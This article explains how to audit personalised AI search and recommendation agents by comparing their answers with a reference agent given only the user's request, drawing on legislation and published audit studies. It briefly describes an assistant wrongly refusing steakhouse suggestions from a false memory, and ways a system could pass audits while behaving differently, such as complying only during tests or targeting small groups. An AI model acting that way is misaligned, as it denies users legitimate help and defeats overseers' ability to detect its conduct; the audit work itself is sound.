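# Intent-only reference agents: auditing search and recommendation agents by rerunning a session without personal data

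## How the audit works

An intent-only reference agent is an AI system that receives a user's request and no other information about the user. An auditor takes a session that a search or recommendation agent handled with access to the user's history, runs the same request through the reference agent, and compares the results. If the two runs return different sources or recommendations, and chance does not explain the difference, the user's history probably affected the first answer.

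The audit applies to retrieval agents, which are AI systems that turn a request into searches, select sources or products, and answer or recommend from them. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, and so does AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Such an agent can choose its sources based on the stated request, meaning what the user has expressly asked for in the session, including any constraints. It can also use personal data, meaning everything else specific to the user that is available to it, including engagement data (records of behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, purchases and return visits), stored memories, profile fields, connected email, and whatever the agent infers from these. The user never sees the answer that the request alone would have produced, so they can't tell from the answer they get how much of it came from personal data.

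### From request to answer

The agent answers a question in five stages: rewriting the question, retrieval, ranking, selection and writing the answer. Personal data can enter at every stage.

People's questions seldom make good search queries, so the agent writes its own. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". AI Mode does this on a larger scale. It breaks a prompt into sub-topics and researches them separately with many generated queries (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

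If the user has memory switched on, ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a search query. In OpenAI's example, a user who has mentioned in an earlier chat that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants they might like, and ChatGPT searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Search Engine Land reported this behaviour in April 2025. Few users would object to this rewrite, but the same mechanism can affect other queries, and because it happens before the search runs, later stages cannot recover a page that no query retrieves. Depending on plan and region, the sources listed in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* include past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

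To retrieve candidates, many systems represent queries and documents as lists of numbers and return the documents closest to the query. *A Survey of Personalization* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that encode the user's preferences into those numbers, so the same query can return different documents. Google's agents also search the user's own accounts. In January 2026, Google brought Personal Intelligence to AI Mode. This opt-in feature connects a user's Google apps, starting with Gmail and Google Photos. In an example from Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, a user needs a coat for a trip. AI Mode could consider the user's preferred brands, find the flight confirmation in Gmail for a March trip to Chicago, and suggest windproof coats.

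Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that the model searches the personal data much as it would search the web. One person's emails and photos far exceed the million tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model can hold at once, so the software selects and condenses the pieces that look relevant. This retrieval step therefore determines which emails reach the model. According to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), Google opened the feature to free users in the United States in March 2026 and began adding Google Wallet to the pool of personal data on 23 November, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow within weeks.

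Ranking puts the candidates in order, and engagement data is obviously useful for this. Stein (2025) announced in *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* that when a user asks AI Mode for a quick lunch spot, it can draw on earlier conversations and on places the user has searched for or tapped on in Search and Maps. From these it might infer that the user likes Italian food or outdoor seating.

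The model then selects sources, opening some of the pages and citing fewer still. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) isolated this stage. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and for each question the search tool returned the same ten articles regardless of the query. Only a short memory about the user varied. A memory that the user likes to read a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. So personal data can change which sources the model cites even when it doesn't affect the search results.

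In the last stage, the answer, the agent decides what to recommend and how to frame it. OpenAI has published pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with memory and one without. In a pair from *Dreaming*, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. The answer without memory leads with Marina Bay and the food halls. The one with memory builds a day around wildlife parks and plays down the food halls because this user dislikes cramped seating. The citations also shift from the tourist board towards the wildlife reserve. OpenAI chose these pairs to show memory at its best, but an auditor needs the same kind of comparison.

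Li and colleagues write the whole process as a single formula:

$$g = G(R(Q(q, p), C, p), \text{prompt}, p, \theta)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $p$ the personal data and $C$ the collection of documents. $Q$ rewrites the request, $R$ retrieves and ranks, and $G$ is the model, with learned parameters $\theta$, that selects and writes the answer $g$. Because $p$ occurs three times, a reference run has to remove it from all three places. If an auditor strips the user's profile from the final prompt but leaves it in $Q$, the model will write its answer without the profile but will still draw on personalised search results.

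### Why clicks and requests come apart

A click records what held someone's attention, which may not be what they asked for. Clicks also depend partly on a result's position on the page. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) note in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* that long-term studies of search engines found that more than half of all clicks went to the top three results. An agent that learns a user's tastes from clicks is therefore learning partly from how an earlier system ordered the page.

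A system can also go wrong by treating behaviour as preference. Venkatachary lists cases that Google regards as known problems. Someone buys heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother, and the model starts to suggest heavy metal concerts. Someone buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day, and the model recommends the second. The model can also apply a correct inference to the wrong request, which Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops.

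These errors come from an agent designed to help the user. A different problem arises if a company uses training or ranking to give the agent an engagement objective, a goal of getting users to click, stay or return. Clicks then become the target instead of evidence about what the user wants. In the formula, this objective is part of $\theta$ or $R$, so deleting $p$ does not remove it. An audit that removes only the personal data can detect an engagement objective when the agent uses the user's history to pursue it, but it will miss an agent that promotes the same clickable pages to everyone.

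### The five steps

An invented session illustrates how the audit works. A user who has spent some months clicking on supplement shops' blogs asks a retrieval agent about the evidence on melatonin for sleep. The agent searches for "best melatonin supplement for sleep" and writes an answer that cites two shop blogs, one news article and two systematic reviews (papers that gather and assess all the trials on a question).

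1. Fix the request. The auditor writes down what the user asked for in this session and any limits the user set. Here that is one question about evidence. The user did not ask which product to buy.
2. Remove the personal data: the click history, the stored memories, the profile, the connected email, and any inference that the agent has already drawn from them, such as a note that the user is "interested in supplements". One switch may not do all of this. Turning off ChatGPT's memory, for instance, still leaves the location that it estimates from the user's IP address.
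3. Rerun. The session as the deployed agent handled it, with the personal data available, is the audited run. The same session with only the stated request is the reference run. Language models vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor needs several runs of each kind.
4. Compare the sources, their order and the recommendations. Suppose the reference agent searches for "melatonin insomnia systematic review" and cites the same two reviews, the same news article, a clinical guideline and a public health page. Three of the five citations match. The two shop blogs have gone. Any measured difference of this sort between two runs is a divergence.
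5. Interpret what remains once the auditor has allowed for run-to-run variation, the divergence that appears between repeated runs with identical inputs. The part beyond that is the excess divergence.

Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step. The shop blogs may turn up in one run out of three regardless of who asks, in which case the click history didn't cause them to appear. Or the click history may have brought them in, so that the user got sales material in reply to a question about evidence. Some divergences are helpful. If a stored memory records that the user works night shifts, the audited run might cite trials on shift workers that the reference run never finds. That divergence is possibly larger, but most users would welcome it. It would count as legitimate personalisation if it serves the stated request and the user has accepted that use of the memory.

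Google will soon add a "Personalization" icon below tailored responses in AI Mode to show the context that AI Mode used, Newsroom America reported. The icon would help with the second step by showing an auditor some of what to remove. It does not replace the third step, because a user who learns that the agent consulted their purchases still doesn't know what it would have cited without them.

### Where the parts come from

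The audit combines comparisons from the study of personalised search, causal methods from audits of social media feeds, and designs from 2026 experiments on agents with access to personal data. There is no established protocol called an "intent-only reference agent".

Researchers have long repeated people's searches under other conditions. *Exposing Inconsistent Search Results with Bobble*, by Feamster, Lee and colleagues, describes a browser plugin that recorded a user's Google query and repeated it from vantage points around the world, showing what people elsewhere would have got. Robertson and colleagues came much closer to the audit described here, because they compared each participant's ordinary results with a depersonalised version of them.

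Researchers recruited 187 people in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Each participant filled in a survey and installed a Chrome extension that ran the same searches at the same time in an ordinary window and an incognito window. The ordinary window had the participant's cookies, logins and search history, while the incognito window withheld the cookies. The list began with 21 political terms such as "Donald Trump", "Republican" and "China". The extension added Google's four suggested completions for each term, which made 105 searches for a participant who finished the list. The researchers collected pairs of result pages for 15,337 searches.

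For every pair, Robertson and colleagues computed a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means identical lists of links. The score gives more weight to differences near the top of the page, where people click. Personalisation was relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for participants logged in to a Google account than for those who were not, and 37.6% higher on 20 January, the day of the inauguration, than on 17 February, the last day of collection. Party affiliation made no significant difference over the whole period. An auditor who had sampled only one day, or only logged-out users, would have got a rather different estimate.

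The design has two weaknesses that carry over to any audit of an agent. First, the reference search may still use personal data. Robertson and colleagues relied on incognito mode to depersonalise the search, and they concede that Google's description of what the mode withholds is unclear. Second, some of the difference between the results may be noise. Each search had one ordinary and one incognito version, with no second incognito search to show how far two identical searches differ. Hannak and colleagues had used identical control accounts for that purpose in a 2013 audit.

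Unlike a search engine in 2017, a deployed agent may let personal data change the query, the results and the choice among them within one session, so an audit of the whole agent must let all three vary. Robertson used the same query in both windows, so personal data could act only through $R$. Hagar froze the search results, so it could act only through $G$. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) supplies another part of the audit, a control condition with no user data. Its agents recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. In the control, the agent received only the task and the list of options, while in other conditions it could also consult the user's profile or inbox.

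People can agree that two runs differ but disagree about why. In June 2018 DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, had 87 adults in the United States search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", both in and out of private mode. DuckDuckGo took the variation in results as evidence that personalisation was feeding filter bubbles, in which people mostly see what they already believe. Google disputed that and called search personalisation mostly a myth, according to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*.

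An audit of a retrieval agent has to answer three questions. The first is what the reference agent may see, such as whether the city, language or previous message of a user asking about melatonin belongs to the request or to the history. The second is how large a difference must be to count, since the same agent can cite different pages on two identical attempts. The third is what a real difference shows, since an answer that omits a shop's blog can get the same score as one that omits a trial on shift workers.

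## What counts as the user's stated request

The stated request is what the user has asked for in the current session and has not withdrawn, including any limits they set and anything their words explicitly refer to. If someone asks for "the cheapest train to York tomorrow", the request includes the destination, the requirement that the fare be the lowest, and tomorrow's date, which the agent looks up because the word "tomorrow" refers to it.

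Suppose a user types "running shoes under £100". The stated request is for running shoes within that price limit. The user bought trail shoes last spring, so the agent may infer that they want trail shoes again. This inferred intent may well be right, but the user hasn't stated it. Two years ago, the user also saved a note that they avoid leather. This is a standing preference, which the user stated, but not for this search. Emails from a physiotherapist show that the user has a bad knee, so a well-cushioned shoe, or a month without running, might be in their interests whatever they typed. A good shop assistant would probably use all of this information, but the reference agent has to work without it because the audit measures what that information adds.

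An agent has to interpret a user's words before it can search for anything. An interpretation counts as part of the stated request if the agent would make the same one for a user it knew nothing about.

The boundary matters because the audit can't detect the effect of anything on the request's side of it. In the notation of the earlier formula, the audit compares $g(q, p)$ with $g(q, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that the agent gets no personal data. Suppose the auditor decides that one item $i$, the user's neighbourhood, belongs to the request. The comparison is now between

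$$g(q \cup \{i\},\; p \setminus \{i\}) \quad \text{and} \quad g(q \cup \{i\},\; \varnothing)$$

If the auditor counts the user's neighbourhood as part of the request, both runs receive it. If the agent then recommends more expensive shoes to people in rich neighbourhoods, the reference agent will too, and the audit will find no difference. If the auditor leaves the neighbourhood out, the audit will detect that effect, along with harmless ones such as a preference for nearby shops.

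### The definition in H.R. 6253

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025), has the most detailed ready-made boundary. Representative Kat Cammack introduced it in the House as H.R. 6253 on 21 November 2025. It defines an "input-transparent algorithm" as a fully automated system that does not use "user-specific data" to select, order or give prominence to information, unless the user expressly provided the data for that purpose. User-specific data is any information about a user or device that "would not necessarily be true of every individual or device". Five clauses set out what counts as expressly provided.

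Clause (i) covers search terms, filters, saved preferences, the resumption of a previous search and, if the user supplies it, their precise current location (to within five miles). It covers speech patterns only if the user supplies them so that the platform can accept spoken input or choose a language. A system could therefore use someone's accent to make out their words, but not to guess where they grew up.

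Clause (ii) adds the user's approximate current location, meaning anything less precise than that. Here the bill does not require the user to supply the location, so a platform could presumably work it out from an IP address.

Clause (iii) covers data that the user has "affirmatively submitted" and that expresses a clear desire to receive particular information. Subscribing to a channel would probably qualify, but watching one of its videos to the end would not.

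Clause (iv) excludes the history of the user's device: web searches and browsing, previous locations, physical activity, interactions with the device, and financial transactions. Yesterday's search for melatonin is therefore excluded unless the user resumes it. Clause (i) then includes the same data because the user has asked for it again.

Clause (v) excludes all inferences about the user or the device, even those drawn from data that clauses (i) and (iii) allow. If someone searches for flights for two adults and a baby, the system may use the word "baby" to find flights, but not to infer that the user is a new parent and move pram advertisements up the page. An audit can't fully enforce this clause because the auditor can delete inferences the agent stored earlier, but a language model makes new ones as it processes the request. Both runs use the same request, so the model can make these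 inferences in both, and comparing the runs won't isolate their effect.

The definition restricts the inputs a ranking can use, but not the goal it optimises. A platform could rank videos by how long the average user watches them and still qualify. The bill would address goals by requiring the platform to tell minors which quantities, such as time spent, its personalised system is designed to optimise, and roughly how much each one counts.

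Under the bill, a system also doesn't count as personalised if it uses only the user's age, and only to fulfil a request to keep unsuitable content away from them. An auditor needs a similar exception. If the deployed agent blocks gambling sites for a 15-year-old and the reference agent doesn't, the audit will measure the effect of the age filter.

H.R. 6253 would not apply to most retrieval agents. It covers people under 18 with an account or profile on platforms that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, and neither ChatGPT nor Google Search is primarily such a forum. On covered platforms, the input-transparent algorithm would be the default, and users could easily switch between it and the personalised one.

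A subcommittee forwarded the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by voice vote on 11 December 2025, according to Open States' page on the *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025). Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 6253* still listed that vote as the latest action in mid-2026. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, with a much shorter definition. Under the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026), a system is not a "personalized recommendation system" if it ranks content solely by the user's language, city or town, or age. That text does not list what a user can expressly provide.

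The detailed definition has a better chance in the Senate. The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced (U.S. Senate, 2025), contains a nearly identical definition that applies to users of any age. It also settles the question about channels by listing the profiles a user follows and the channels they subscribe to as data expressly provided. The Senate Commerce Committee voted on 5 August 2026 to send an amended version of the bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

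### Google's setting and Article 38

Google draws the line differently. Its Search services, which include Maps, Shopping and News, have a Personalized Recommendations setting. When it is on, Google can use a person's age, gender, likes, saved items, activity on Google sites, and data from other services they have linked. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists what Google still uses when the setting is off. Search uses the current location, from the IP address or the device, along with language, device type and recent searches. It also uses saved addresses to work out what "near Work" means. Saved places, collections and watchlists still appear, and Google News still recognises publisher subscriptions.

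Most of this would fit within H.R. 6253, but the use of recent searches would not, unless the user was resuming one of them. Google uses these searches to understand what the person is looking for "right now", and its description sets no limit on how old they can be. If the user in the melatonin session had looked up supplement brands ten minutes before asking about the evidence, turning the setting off might not remove the data that brought in the shop blogs.

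The setting also doesn't stop Google from saving a user's history. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the company is separating the two controls, so a user can have history on and recommendations off. YouTube and Gemini Apps save history under other settings.

European law takes a third approach. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that is "not based on profiling" as defined in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law firm William Fry explains in *For You AI Recommender Systems and the Digital Services Act* that profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate certain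 things about a person. Article 38 therefore restricts how platforms use data, without listing specific inputs. Using someone's city to find a pharmacy is probably not profiling, but using it to estimate their income probably is.

The courts have not specified which inputs a non-profiled feed may use, either. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. As Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design*, the dispute was about whether Facebook and Instagram users could find the non-profiled option and whether it stayed on. Meta's apps had been returning people to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice, and an appeal court upheld the order in March 2026. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri finds the DSA's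 duties on recommender systems still largely vague.

Regulators and companies also disagree about whether Article 38 restricts data collection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) proposed in draft guidelines that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user while the non-profiling option is active. Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains such a rule. An audit of a single session does not need to resolve that dispute, because it tests only whether the agent used the data.

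The table sets the three approaches beside the boundary used here for the reference agent. The entries for Article 38 are interpretations.

| Input | H.R. 6253 | Google, setting off | DSA Article 38 | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and filters of the request | Allowed | Used | Allowed | Receives them |
| Current location | Allowed; precise location only if the user supplies it | Used | Allowed unless it feeds a profile | Receives it if the request refers to it |
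| Recent searches | Excluded unless the user resumes one | Used as context | Unclear | Receives only this session's messages |
| Saved preferences and items | Allowed | Saved addresses and items still used | Unclear | Receives them only if the request refers to them |
| Browsing history, purchases, past locations | Excluded | Not used to personalise recommendations | Excluded if used for profiling | Does not receive them |
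| Stored inferences about the user | Excluded | Not used to personalise recommendations | Excluded in most cases | Does not receive them |

The reference agent gets less information than the other three approaches would allow, mainly because it doesn't automatically get saved preferences. If both runs received a saved preference, the auditor couldn't tell what effect it had. A law that gives people a usable alternative to a personalised feed has a different purpose, and good reason to let them keep the preferences they saved.

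### Hard cases

"Near me" is fairly easy to handle because the words refer to the user's current location. The reference agent should receive that location at the same precision as the deployed agent did. Without it, the reference agent would have to guess a city, and the audit would mostly measure the effect of that guess. The reference agent should not receive the user's home address or the places they visited last week.

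If the request doesn't refer to a location, as in the melatonin session, the auditor should leave the city out of the rerun. The country, language and date should still be the same in both runs, even if the user didn't mention them. Melatonin, for example, is a prescription medicine in Britain and a food supplement in the United States, so a search run from the wrong country may return different pages for reasons unrelated to the user's history.

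Limits the user set earlier in the session still apply. Suppose someone shopping for a coat writes "under £150" in the first message and "only waterproof ones" three turns later. The reference agent needs both, so it should receive all the user's messages from the session, except anything the user has taken back. If it got only the last message, it might return £300 coats, and the auditor could mistake the difference for personalisation. A conversation the user reopens the next day counts as the same session, much as H.R. 6253 allows for a search to be resumed.

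The agent's replies are a greater risk because personal data may have affected them. If the agent lists several coats and the user writes "tell me more about the second one", the reference agent should receive the name of that coat but not the rest of the list.

A dietary allergy is a harder case. A user who saved a peanut allergy eight months ago asks for a Thai recipe for tonight. The reference agent should not receive the allergy, because the user didn't mention it in this session. Most people with an allergy would think it too obvious to repeat, and a deployed agent that ignored it could do serious harm, but nobody will cook from the reference agent's answer. The auditor can then run the request a third time with only the allergy restored. If the recipes now match those from the audited run, the allergy explains why the first two runs differed, and the auditor can rule out the user's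 clicks on cookery sites as the cause. This test doesn't show whether the agent was right to use the allergy.

"Restaurants I'd like" is the hardest case because the request refers to the user's profile. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT answered a similar request by searching for vegan restaurants, which the user had in effect asked it to do. If the reference agent received only the words of the request, it would list popular restaurants, and the difference would show only that the deployed agent had done what the user asked. So the reference agent should also receive whatever the user has said about food in their own words, such as "I'm vegan", but not clicks, purchases, or the agent's conclusions from them. The audit can then test whether this other data changed the answer.

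Some people who ask for restaurants they'd like surely know that the agent has a profile of them and want it to use all of it. An auditor can't identify those users from the wording of the request, so it is best to report these sessions separately. If the user has never told the agent anything about food, the reference agent has only the request to work from, and the comparison will mean little.

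Some requests are too vague to act on, such as "find me something good". The reference agent should still receive only the user's words, and it may well reply with a question. The auditor shouldn't answer that question from the user's profile, because this would put the personal data back in. If the user answered a similar question during the original session, the auditor can reuse that answer. Otherwise the auditor has nothing to compare and should drop the session. Personal data probably matters most when the request is vague, so an audit that drops many vague sessions will tend to underestimate how much personal data affects the agent's answers. The auditor should therefore report how many it dropped.

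### When there is no request

A home feed is an extreme version of the same problem. The user opens an app and asks for nothing, but the app recommends things anyway.

YouTube shows what can happen when a platform removes the profile and has no request to replace it. EDRi, a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups, examined YouTube's website and mobile apps in February 2026 and submitted its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) to the Belgian regulator in March. EDRi found that users can get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their YouTube History, which takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. The home page then shows only a prompt to turn the history back on. Recommendations appear only once the user plays a video, next to it on the website and below it in the app. EDRi presumes that these don't rely on profiling.

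EDRi argues that the blank page violates Article 38, because the article requires an option for each recommender system and the home page's recommender has none. It suggests filling the page with popular videos, or with those that other users have watched most in the past hour, day or week. That would be more useful to viewers, but for an auditor, a blank page is roughly what an intent-only agent should produce when nobody has asked it for anything. Every video on a personalised home page differs from a blank page, so the auditor learns nothing by comparing the two.

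An auditor can compare the home page with a list of popular videos, but the result depends on which list the auditor picks. If someone mostly watches chess, their home page will share almost nothing with the most-watched videos of the past hour. It may share a lot with the newest videos from the channels they subscribe to, a list the Senate's definition would allow. The user asked for neither list, so comparing the home page with either one can't measure how far YouTube departed from what the user wanted.

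Once the user plays a video, the auditor can play the same video with and without the user's history and compare the recommendations beside it. This tests whether the history changed the recommendations. It can't show that they strayed from the user's request, because a user who chooses one video hasn't asked for another. To test that, the auditor needs sessions in which the user asked for something.

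Even with a clear request, the result depends on where the auditor draws the boundary. In the running-shoe example, the deployed agent might recommend five pairs: two because of the saved note about leather, one because a shop in the user's city has it in stock, one because the user bought trail shoes last spring, and one that it would recommend to anyone. An auditor who follows H.R. 6253 gives the reference agent the note and the city, and finds that one pair in five depends on personal data. An auditor who uses the stricter boundary withholds both and finds that four in five do. The agent and the session are the same, and neither auditor has made a mistake. Readers can't interpret either figure without knowing the boundary, so the auditor should publish, along with the result, what both runs received, what the reference agent did not receive, and how the auditor decided doubtful cases.

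## Which system should serve as the reference

After deciding what the reference agent may see, the auditor has to choose the agent itself. In the melatonin session, the deployed agent cited two shop blogs, and the auditor wants to know whether the user's click history caused it to cite them. The auditor could put the user's question to the same agent with the history removed, to another company's agent, or to the same agent with the provider's personalisation setting switched off. The auditor could also use no agent and take the five newest pages that mention melatonin. All four lists would probably differ from the one the user got, but for different reasons.

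### Four candidates

The same-model reference is the audited system with the personal data removed. The model, its instructions, the search index and the ranking stay the same, so if the removal is complete, any excess divergence comes from the personal data. The other candidates don't isolate a single cause as cleanly.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) uses a same-model comparison to decide which memories an assistant should keep. For each memory, the method generates three test requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where the circumstances have changed. The same model then answers each request with and without the memory. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant records that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday,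 and the assistant refuses to suggest one. Without the memory, the model would presumably have listed steakhouses, so the comparison would trace the refusal to the false memory.

Even in this design, the two runs differ by slightly more than the data, because the run with the memory also gets an instruction to use it only where relevant. A deployed agent's software may well add similar instructions when it inserts a user's profile, and the auditor would then measure the combined effect of the profile and the instructions.

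An independent agent comes from another developer and receives only the stated request. It may therefore lack habits that the deployed agent has with or without the user's history. But its model, index and ranking also differ, and any of these could explain why it leaves out the shop blogs. Its index may not contain them, or its ranking may favor medical journals. The auditor can rule out some of this by also running the same-model reference. If the shop blogs still appear without the history, the two companies' agents differ on the blogs for some reason other than this user's history. An auditor could also give both agents identical search results, much as Hagar did with the ten election articles. That would remove the differences in index and ranking, but it would also hide any effect of the personal data on the search.

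The provider's own non-personalised mode is the easiest reference to get, since a user can usually reach it through a setting. The comparison shows what the user would gain or lose by changing that setting, which may differ from the effect of the personal data. Google's setting, for example, leaves recent searches in use, so they would influence both runs and the comparison would miss their effect. The options without profiling that European law requires may leave similar gaps.

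A mode can also change things other than the data. X, formerly Twitter, has an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) explains that in 2023 the algorithmic feed added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, moved some posts up and hid others. A difference between the two feeds therefore reflects both the larger pool of posts and the ranking. Still, both feeds were open to every user, so the researchers could run their experiment without X's cooperation.

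A simple rule, such as newest first or cheapest first, has no model and no hidden goal, and anyone can check that the auditor applied it correctly. But it is a poor reference for most searches. The five newest pages that mention melatonin would share almost nothing with a competent answer about the evidence, so the divergence would mostly show that the agent ranks pages by relevance. A rule works much better when the request itself states it. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to York tomorrow, and the agent recommends a £48 ticket when a £31 one is on sale. A list sorted by fare shows that the agent didn't do what the user asked, but not whether the cause was the user's history, a commission or an out-of-date price.

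A simple rule such as newest first isn't neutral either, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demoted posts by traditional media relative to the chronological feed. One could also say that the chronological feed favoured news organisations, many of which post all day. The comparison measures the difference between the feeds but can't show which one is distorted.

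### Baseline feeds and reference feeds

The most careful definitions of a reference come from work on social media, where users make no request that could define it. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes that regulators compare what a platform shows each user with a baseline feed, the content that the user would see without filtering. The paper divides the available content into two pools. The baseline pool holds what the user has agreed to see, such as updates from friends and posts by people they follow. The injected pool holds what the platform may add, such as adverts and suggested posts. The platform builds its feed from both pools, while the default baseline feed is a random draw from the baseline pool alone. On Twitter, the baseline could instead be the chronological timeline.

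The two feeds can contain different posts, but they have to be similar enough that the user would make similar decisions after reading either one. Cen and colleagues call this property decision robustness. In their thought experiment, a user reads the platform's feed, then decides where to eat, which shoes to buy and whom to vote for. In an otherwise identical universe, the same user reads the baseline feed, then faces the same decisions. The platform's filtering is decision-robust if an auditor who saw both sets of decisions could not say with confidence which set came from which feed, whatever the decisions were about.

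Nobody can observe the second universe, so the auditor tests the feeds instead. The platform supplies a feed of $m$ posts from its own algorithm and another from the baseline algorithm, and the auditor shuffles them so that neither has a label. The auditor then treats the posts in each feed as independent draws from a probability distribution with $r$ unknown parameters, and estimates those parameters as $\hat\theta'$ for one feed and $\hat\theta''$ for the other. The platform fails if

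$$(\hat\theta' - \hat\theta'')^{\top} I\, (\hat\theta' - \hat\theta'') > \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\alpha)$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the posts determine the parameters. The auditor calculates the left-hand side twice, with $I$ taken at each estimate, and the platform fails if either result is too large. On the right, $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept, and $\chi^2_r(1-\alpha)$ is the matching cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. The auditor repeats the test for a set of users, who can be synthetic, and the platform has to pass for all of them.

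Cen and colleagues use the toy example of a platform that shows only posts estimating today's temperature. Suppose the estimates in each feed have a standard deviation of one degree, the auditor needs to estimate only the average, and $\alpha$ is 1%. With 30 posts in each feed, the cut-off is $(2/30) \times 6.63$, or about 0.44. The platform fails if the two averages differ by more than the square root of that, about 0.67 degrees. With only five posts, the same as the number of citations in the melatonin answer, the averages could differ by 1.6 degrees before the platform failed. The test is designed for long feeds, and an auditor who applied it to one short answer would miss many differences.

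The idealised test's main guarantee is that, if both feeds come from the same distribution, it wrongly fails the platform with probability at most $\alpha$ as the feeds grow long. With only one parameter, it is also the best unbiased test for detecting real differences. Cen and colleagues can't prove this for more parameters, so they describe the audit as enforcing decision robustness only approximately. The guarantee depends on the posts being independent draws and on the auditor having chosen a suitable family of distributions. Passing the audit shows only that the auditor couldn't detect a difference.

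Variety makes the test easier to pass, because a more varied feed gives less precise estimates. Cen and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives platforms a reason not to build echo chambers. They also prove that under certain conditions passing costs the platform nothing. Roughly, the platform keeps the features of the feed that earn money and varies the others until the test can no longer distinguish the feeds. This may reassure a regulator worried about profits, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, because an agent could likewise keep citing the shop blogs and hide them among a wider mix of sources.

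Cen and colleagues recommend other regulations alongside theirs because they acknowledge another limit. If a user enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain them, and a platform that stays close to that baseline will show them too. A stated request can also reflect a user's bad choices. If someone asks for proof that melatonin cures cancer, the reference agent will probably search for it. A deployed agent that knew the user had cancer might first show advice from an oncology clinic, and the audit would record a divergence.

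In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2024) define the reference feed as what the platform would show if it selected content only for the user's benefit. The platform still filters content and can use everything it knows about the user, but with a different goal. A same-model reference instead removes the personal data and keeps the platform's goal. Huleihel and Refael's comparison is much better suited to an auditor who suspects that the platform optimizes for engagement, but someone must first specify what benefits the user.

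Huleihel and Refael's own example shows how hard that is. They split the platform's reward into three parts: personalisation, advertising revenue, and "selfish" gains, such as what the platform learns by running a social experiment on the user. The reference feed drops only the selfish part. It is meant to follow the user's interests alone, but it still maximises advertising revenue because the example assumes that users have agreed to that. They stress that this is one possible construction and that there is more than one fair way to filter content. They add that requiring closeness to a whole set of references might be more robust.

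They also change the test. Cen and colleagues look at a single moment, and Huleihel and Refael object that an uncooperative platform could comply while being tested and at no other time. Their auditor follows feeds over time and estimates how likely each piece of content is to follow each other piece. For user $u$, let $P_u(i,j)$ be the probability that item $j$ follows item $i$ in the reference feed, and $Q_u(i,j)$ the same probability in the platform's feed. With $U$ users, the measure is

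$$V = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u} \max_i \sum_j \left| P_u(i,j) - Q_u(i,j) \right|$$

For each user, the auditor finds the item after which the two feeds differ most, then averages that difference over all users. Averaging makes the audit less sensitive to a few unusual accounts, but Huleihel and Refael acknowledge that it can also hide targeting of a small group. A platform could promote one presidential candidate to the handful of users most likely to tip an election, show everyone else the reference feed, and still pass the audit.

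### How the reference changed the verdict on Twitter

Two auditors can use sound methods on the same feed and still disagree because they chose different references. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with two references. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the engagement ranking, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed at the same moment. Participants then read the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. They also answered questions about emotion and, for political tweets, about partisanship and hostility.

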